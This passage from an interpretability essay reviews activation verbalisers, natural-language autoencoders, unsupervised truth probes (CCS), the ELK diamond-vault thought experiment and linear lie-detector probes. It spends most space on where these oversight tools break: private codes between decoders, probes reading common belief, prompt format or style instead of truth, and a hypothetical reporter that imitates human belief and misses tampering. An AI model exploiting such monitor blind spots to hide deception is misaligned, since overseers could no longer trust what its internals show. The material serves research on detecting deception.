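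A verbaliser could reach the same score by recovering the text and then answering from its own knowledge. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the input from the activations at layer 15. They gave the reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model, which averaged about 0.64 across the six sets, compared with 0.61 for the verbaliser on activations from the same layer. The verbaliser did better on the positions athletes play (0.68 against 0.58) and worse on the countries that foods come from (0.30 against 0.59). These results show that recovering the text is enough to answer most of these questions, but not that the verbaliser works that way.

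Some training methods encourage decoders to reconstruct text from an activation. Activation oracles learn partly by predicting the text around an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained some oracles on the similar task of reproducing the preceding tokens, then trained them to answer questions. On one evaluation, the oracles that had received the most training on the first task produced attempted reconstructions of the text instead of answering the question.

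The same doubt applies to other results. Huang and colleagues gave the target a "top-secret shortcut" containing the answer to a question about prime numbers, and their verbaliser was far more likely than the target to reveal that the target had used it. But the shortcut was in the user's message, so another model reading that message might have revealed this too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full input would probably score well on all five evaluations they used to track training progress. They used these evaluations only to compare autoencoders with one another.

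Li and colleagues also trained Ministral to read Llama's activations. Accuracy on currencies fell from 0.79 to zero, and the highest accuracy on any of the six sets was 0.20. This result is hard to interpret, because Ministral may have failed to learn the format of another model's activations. So researchers can't yet rule out shared knowledge by switching to an unrelated verbaliser.

### Facts that only the target has learned

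A cleaner test teaches the target facts that the verbaliser has never seen. Li and colleagues invented people with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, then fine-tuned the target on their biographies. In the first version, the attributes fitted the names, so a surname was a clue to the country. The LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time, compared with 36% for a model given only the question. When the team shuffled the attributes among the people, the verbaliser's score fell to 3%. In a third version, both names and attributes were fantasy words, and the verbalisers scored zero on all six attributes, although the target had learned the facts.

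They then reversed the arrangement, teaching the fantasy facts to the verbaliser and not to the target. A verbaliser that reported only the target's knowledge should have scored zero, but Patchscopes averaged 0.37 across the six attributes and the LatentQA verbaliser 0.27. In a related experiment where both models had learned the fantasy facts, the averages were 0.35 and 0.24. Luck probably explains part of these scores, because that experiment allowed at most ten answers per attribute and Patchscopes usually gets a separate attempt at each layer. Even so, the target's knowledge made no visible difference to the scores. The complexity penalty for fine-tuning would not catch this problem if the verbaliser had learned the facts during pretraining.

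Later verbalisers do better on tests of this kind. The activation oracles that named 21% of the secret words were copies of the model from before it learned any secret, and the prompts did not mention the words. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tighter control, in which a verbaliser trained on the original model read the activations of three fine-tuned copies, each with a different secret word. The verbaliser gave three different answers. Since it was the same verbaliser and the same input text each time, the differences must have come from the copies.

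A verbaliser can produce the correct word by chance. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counts how often the descriptions for each fine-tuned model mention the other models' secrets. Most words rarely appeared this way, but "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions for Qwen models that had a different secret. A researcher who tested only the model whose secret was "book" would have considerably overestimated the verbaliser's ability to detect secrets.

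*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes a test that needs no fine-tuned targets. The oracle receives activations from the same tokens in different contexts, and the test checks whether its answers differ. An oracle that recognises only the tokens would fail, but one that recovers the earlier text from the activations and draws its own conclusions could still pass.

### Descriptions that reconstruct an activation without being true

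A natural-language autoencoder's description of an activation can be checked by testing whether the reconstructor can recover the activation from it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a description only has to identify the activation to pass this test, as a serial number identifies a car without describing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that the training objective doesn't require a description to be readable or related to the activation's content.

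Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested this on a public autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, reconstructions from its descriptions scored 0.84. He then replaced one specific claim at a time with a false one and measured how much the score dropped. The 'change made a noticeable difference for only about 2% of the 1,517 claims. The true share is probably higher, because in a control experiment the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. If the main test missed claims at the same rate, the share would still be under 10%. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected the reconstruction, but masking the content words ruined it. The reconstructor seems to rely on the gist of a description and ignore most of its details.

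Dingeto found a different failure in small artificial models, where he knew exactly what each text contained. In all five ordinary training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed a private code, in which false words helped the reconstructor recover the activation. He exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately. The share of coded claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims kept their effect.

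Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in the Claude autoencoders, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly affected the reconstruction. This test is good at detecting codes in punctuation or phrasing, but it could miss the kind Dingeto found, since a false word is still false when translated and may still carry the same signal. A separately trained reconstructor is the better check.

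*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a deliberate attempt to produce false descriptions. The researchers trained one Qwen autoencoder in the normal way and another that started from summaries in which Claude had tried to make every statement false. The first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, even though a language model judge rated 99.3% of the second one's claims implausible. Training also reduced the share of the normal autoencoder's claims that were rated plausible from 21% to 7.6%. One possible explanation for the second autoencoder's high score is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder that started from only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with the last token, still explained 67%.

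These were small experiments on an older model. In the same work, the autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was right about themes 64% of the time and about specific details 24% of the time, yet it explained only 61% of the variance. Reconstruction is therefore a poor guide to whether descriptions are true, even when comparing autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

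Interventions provide better evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with a description that suggested Claude was planning to end a rhyme with "rabbit", and changed it to be about "mouse" instead. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activations. Claude then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This supports the description's claim about the rhyme, but not its other claims.

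A small decoder can also check a large one. Dingeto trained a small target model, Pythia-160M, with an extra objective that kept chosen content easy for a linear probe to read. A new probe then scored a true claim by the verbaliser higher than a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The method works only for content chosen in advance, so it loses much of a verbaliser's appeal.

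### Tests to ask for

1. **A model that reads only the text.** Use the same language model, fine-tuned on the same questions, and give it everything the target had read. If it answers as well as the verbaliser, the result shows only that the activations contain the input. A verbaliser that fails to beat it may still be reading something real, but the test provides no evidence of that.

2. **Shuffled activations.** Keep each question but supply the activations from a different input. Any accuracy above guessing must come from the question and from the verbaliser's expectations about likely answers. For a natural-language autoencoder, compare each reconstruction with activations from other inputs, as Dingeto did to set the zero point of his scale. Random vectors make a weaker control, because they may be so unlike real activations that the verbaliser produces nonsense.

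3. **Activations from an untrained network.** Randomise the target, keep the verbaliser's pretrained weights and fine-tune it on the new activations with the same data. Without this fine-tuning the test is too easy to pass, because the verbaliser would fail on any unfamiliar format. With it, the verbaliser may learn to recover the words from the untrained network's activations and answer from those. Training one oracle for an 8-billion-parameter model took Karvonen and colleagues 10 hours on an H100 graphics processor, so a comparison with 20 random networks would take about 200.

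4. **Questions whose answer is not in the text.** Teach different secrets to several copies of the target, give all of them the same prompts, and use a verbaliser that has never seen the secrets. Count how often it names each secret for each copy. A secret counts as found only if the verbaliser names it much more often for the right copy than for the others.

A verbaliser's failure to mention a concept is weak evidence that the target lacks it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles fine-tuned to have blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes whether a concept is present in an activation from whether an oracle can put it into words. A linear probe can check for the concept in the activation with little compute.

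## Short decoders that read the wrong concept

A probe meant to detect nouns can be short, accurate and repeatable even if it responds only to word frequency. Penalising its size won't expose the mistake, because word frequency may be at least as easy to read from the activations as part of speech. This kind of false finding matters most in the search for what a model represents as true. Many other concepts, such as what most people believe or what the model is likely to output, match the truth on nearly every statement a person can label.

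### Searching for truth without labels

A model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and people can't label statements they can't check. Burns, Ye and colleagues therefore looked for truth in a model's activations without using labels (*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, 2022). Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

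The researcher writes each yes-or-no question with both answers, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". She runs both versions through the model and saves their activations. From each "Yes" version she subtracts the average of all the "Yes" versions, and she does the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply respond to the last word. A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities of being true, p⁺ and p⁻. Training reduces the average, over all questions, of the sum of two losses:

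consistency loss = (p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))²

confidence loss = (the smaller of p⁺ and p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, add up to 1. A probe that always answers 50% meets this condition, but its confidence loss is 0.25 on every question. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. Neither loss determines which side of the boundary means "yes", so Burns and colleagues tried both assignments and reported the higher accuracy.

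They claimed that few other features of a language model are likely to satisfy these conditions. Across ten data sets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with a correction for bias towards one answer, averaged 67.2%, and a linear probe trained on labels averaged 83.7%. A CCS probe trained on one data set usually worked on others, even when the answers were "positive" and "negative" instead of "yes" and "no".

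Another test put wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. However, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. A simpler method did almost as well as CCS. It took the main direction of variation in the differences between "Yes" and "No" activations, ignored consistency, and averaged 70.1%.

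### Why consistency doesn't single out truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve a CCS loss of zero. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. Set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. One of them is always 0, so the confidence loss is also zero. The same argument works for any other yes-or-no property.

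A second theorem shows that for any probe and any pattern of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the pattern, the new probe replaces each of the two probabilities, p⁺ and p⁻, with 1 minus that probability. This only changes the sign of p⁺ + p⁻ − 1, so the consistency loss stays the same. The confidence loss also stays the same if it treats high and low probabilities alike, as it does after a correction by Farquhar and colleagues.

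The theorems don't guarantee that a linear probe can produce all these patterns, or that training would find them. But Cover's count of labellings suggests that a linear probe has enough capacity for most of them. A data set of 600 questions gives 1,200 vectors, and a linear probe on 4,096 activations could bring the loss close to zero for almost any pattern of answers to the questions. The probe's answers on new questions then depend mostly on which feature is most prominent in the activations.

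Farquhar and colleagues asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. CCS and two standard ways of grouping data, principal component analysis and k-means clustering, all predicted the sentiment well without these words, but adding them reduced the accuracy of all three to about 50%. The two standard methods now predicted which word was there, as did many of the 50 CCS runs, some with 100% accuracy.

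Farquhar and colleagues got a similar result by inserting a sentence in which a character called Alice gave a random opinion of the review. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. The probes may not have read her beliefs, though. The researchers point out that a probe could get the same score by detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one in the answer.

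In a subtler version, the prompt included no opinion from Alice on the text in question, but described her as always giving wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS runs then gave wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. The standard methods mostly still gave the right answers.

All these probes were linear, so the "Banana" probe had exactly as many weights as a sentiment probe. Its code could even be shorter, because a probe can use less precise weights when its feature separates the activations widely. A small decoder for the right concept also existed, since a linear probe trained on the true labels worked well in every experiment. A description-length test on those labels would have rejected the "Banana" probe, because it doesn't help compress them. CCS uses no labels, so it can't apply this test.

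*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that subtracting the averages removes the most salient difference between the two versions, but that the next most salient one need not be knowledge. Its method also normalises the activations within clusters, which should weaken a distracting feature that splits the questions into groups. This makes CCS less likely to pick up distracting features, but it still doesn't give CCS a way to identify truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to persist even if researchers add more consistency conditions, because a character's beliefs can be as consistent as the model's own knowledge.

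### Translating the model or imitating a person

Labels solve the "Banana" problem only where people can label correctly. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical case where they can't. A vault protects a diamond, and a model called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a given series of actions. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a false picture. To forecast that picture, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations.

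A second program, the reporter, is a decoder that reads those activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People train it on scenes they understand. Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the predictor's own representation of the diamond and translates it into human terms. The human simulator takes the predicted video and predicts what a person watching it would believe. The two give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so the training data can't separate them. They disagree in the cases where the answer matters most, when the tampering is too clever for a person to notice.

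Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would always favour the translator. They would accept a proposal only if they could think of no case where it would fail, and they found a counterexample to every proposal.

A size penalty seems to favour the translator, because the translator needs only definitions of a few concepts, while the human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people understand the vault. This can fail if the predictor is very large and represents the room as atoms or fields. The translator then needs a long series of definitions to get from those to a diamond, but the human simulator stays the same length because people's understanding of the vault hasn't changed.

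A penalty on computation time could favor the translator over the human simulator, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while the simulator has to reason from the video every time. But if people can easily understand the training scenes, imitating their reasoning is quick, and translating from a huge predictor may be slower. Christiano and colleagues found this counterexample less decisive than the others because they could not rule out a set of training problems hard enough to give the translator a lasting speed advantage.

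The predictor produces the video at the end of its computation, but the translator can read the diamond's location earlier. Penalising dependence on later variables should therefore favour the translator over a reporter that needs the video. This can fail if a thief first disables the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the camera is disabled, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter that predicts human belief can then answer sooner than the translator.

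Another proposal was to penalise reporters that work with many different predictors, since a human simulator needs only the video, while a translator depends on the predictor's details. But a human simulator could avoid the penalty by including a description of its own predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other. That description is short if the predictor follows simple laws. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe a further proposal, to penalise a reporter whose activations help another model predict human behaviour. But an honest reporter's activations would help too, because people are usually right about what they see.

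### An example in bits

Suppose two reporters, a human simulator and a translator, correctly say whether the diamond is in the vault in each of 10,000 scenes, half with the diamond and half without. The human simulator consists of 40 rules for judging a video, at 50 bits each, or 2,000 bits in total. The translator has to list the predictor's variables that together encode the diamond's location. A small predictor has about a million variables, so identifying one takes 20 bits, and listing the 20 it needs takes 400. A large predictor has about a billion variables, so identifying one takes 30 bits, and the location is spread over 200 of them, so the list takes 6,000.

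| Reporter | Length with small predictor (bits) | Length with large predictor (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Human simulator | 40 × 50 = 2,000 | 40 × 50 = 2,000 |
| Direct translator | 20 × 20 = 400 | 200 × 30 = 6,000 |

With the large predictor, the human simulator is 4,000 bits shorter. Both reporters save thousands of bits compared with the uniform code, so neither result is due to chance. Collecting more scenes of the same kind doesn't help, because both reporters get those right too and the difference stays at 4,000 bits.

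Scenes in which a person would be wrong do help, if the researcher knows the truth about them from another source. If each reporter gives its answer a probability of 99%, a wrong answer adds about 6.6 bits more than a right one, so about 600 such scenes would cancel the 4,000 bits. But if all 600 use the same camera trick, the human simulator can handle them with one extra 50-bit rule. The translator would be shorter only if there were more than 80 different tricks, with at least eight scenes for each.

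Mistakes in the labels instead favour the human simulator. If the people who labelled the scenes were sometimes fooled, the human simulator, unlike the translator, reproduces their mistakes. With the small predictor, the translator is 1,600 bits shorter, but about 240 such mistakes among the 10,000 labels would make the human simulator shorter overall.

### When the shortest decoder is the right one

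Preferring short decoders can favor the intended concept if the model already uses it, because a decoder then only has to find it. Suppose one direction in a language model's activations separates true from false statements about cities, Spanish vocabulary and chemical symbols. A single linear probe that reads this direction covers all three topics. A decoder that ignored it would have to store facts about each topic and would grow with every new one. With enough varied data, the linear probe should become the shortest decoder that fits.

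This argument depends on the network holding the concept in a compact form, the labels being correct, and the data including cases where the rival concepts give different answers. It also depends on no rival having a direction of its own, which is doubtful for language models. Farquhar and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people. If "most people believe this" is also a single direction, a probe for it is as short as a probe for truth on every topic.

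Some evidence suggests that simple truth probes generalise. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that, in capable models but not in weaker ones, probes trained only on simple statements transferred well to logical combinations of statements, short question answering and claims about a supplied text. According to the paper, however, these probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted human beliefs and objective facts. Transfer between topics doesn't show which of the two a probe reads, because a probe for either would transfer.

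### How far probes for truth and deception depend on their data

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, compared eight probes from earlier work, all linear, which differed mainly in their training data. They had three language models answer questions in the role of 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and also as an ordinary assistant. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the ordinary assistant consistently says, even if the character would believe it.

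At first, most probes separated true answers from false ones fairly well. But every false answer followed a character prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The team then placed true and false answers after the same character prompt. They also built three tests in which truth conflicted with a rival concept. In the likelihood test, earlier examples made a false answer more probable. In the belief test, the prompt described a character who privately held a false belief. In the compliance test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction. For example, the model had to put the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the choices were "(13)" and "[11]".

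The table gives results for five probes on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters. Each score is an AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a true answer above a false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe almost always ranks the false answer higher.

| Training data | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
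| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The last row is the team's own probe. Its training data resemble those in the first row, with one more topic and a set of questions in which the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer. The labels for these questions still follow the facts, so truth conflicts with both compliance and likelihood during training. The probe is linear like the others, so the improvement comes from the data rather than the probe's size.

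The perfect scores in the last three columns are partly a result of the training data, which the team designed with those rival concepts in mind. The result with the same character prompt is better evidence, because the probe never trained on such characters. It scored at least 0.900 on all three models with either arrangement of prompts. Other rival concepts probably remain unidentified. On Gemma 4, the newest of the three models, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on all three tests of rival concepts but scored 0.171 when the answers shared a character prompt.

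The wording of the prompts also matters. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute 70.6% of the variance in the performance of deception probes to the choice of prompt. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* measured how wording changes the directions used by probes that detect whether a model is being evaluated. Each direction is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that suggest ordinary use. Two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when only the tasks differed, and 0.3749 (an angle of about 68 degrees) when only the wording differed.

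The wording also determined whether the probe score rose or fell with model size. Across four models, the score rose with 21 of 36 combinations of wording and fell with the other 15. Differences between the models explained only 0.8% of the variance. The study measured evaluation awareness and refusal, not truth, but researchers often build truth directions in the same way.

A truth direction can reverse between layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of this form. But the probes in layers 4 to 10 ranked nearly all negated statements the wrong way round, treating "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. They had apparently read something closer to whether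 the city and country belonged together. Probes from the middle layers handled both forms. Adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple statement also made the learned direction almost perpendicular to the original.

Making a probe smaller can make it perform worse. Kumar (2026) found in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that probes with AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on varied styles restored the average AUROC to about 0.98, even on styles the probes had not seen. Probes restricted to a single direction reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while those that used five or more dimensions consistently recovered the signal. A strict size penalty could have removed dimensions the probe needed, and it would not have replaced training on varied styles.

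### Data that separate the rival concepts

To guard against this, the researcher first lists rival concepts that the probe might read instead of the intended one. For truth, the list should include what people commonly believe, how probable the text is, whether the answer follows instructions, what a character in the prompt believes, and whether the sentence contains a negation. For each rival, she collects examples where its label would differ from that of the intended concept, and labels them correctly for the intended concept. She adds the examples for some rivals to the training data, so that a probe that reads one of those rivals makes errors and its code gets longer. She keeps the examples for at least one other rival for testing only, since success on a rival the probe was trained against is less informative.

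A researcher should report a probe's results separately for the test examples where truth and common belief differ. If only 100 of 10,000 test examples are of this kind, a probe that reads common belief can still be 99% accurate overall. On these examples, an AUROC close to 0 is more informative than one of 0.5, because it suggests that the probe reads common belief.

Tests of transfer should change one thing at a time, such as the topic, sentence form, style, layer or prompt wording. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* estimates that comparing models requires about nine combinations of wording, on favourable assumptions, but most studies use one. A researcher who plans to use different probes for different kinds of deception should decide in advance which probe to use for each kind. Natarajan and colleagues found that picking the best probe for each kind raised performance by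 0.108, compared with 0.032 for a single general probe, but they chose the probes after seeing the results.

A probe may fail to transfer even when it reads the right concept. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on claims about how many of two cities were in a given country. It scored 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82. The first probe may have read a shortcut, since a model can check two cities without counting. Or the model may represent truth differently when it has to count, in which case both probes could be reading truth.

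Separating examples are hardest to find where people can't tell what is true. Christiano and colleagues suggest having one person operate the vault and try to fool the others, then label the scenes from her own knowledge. This exposes a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a more careful observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. That reporter would pass every test people could construct but miss tampering that depends on facts no person understands.
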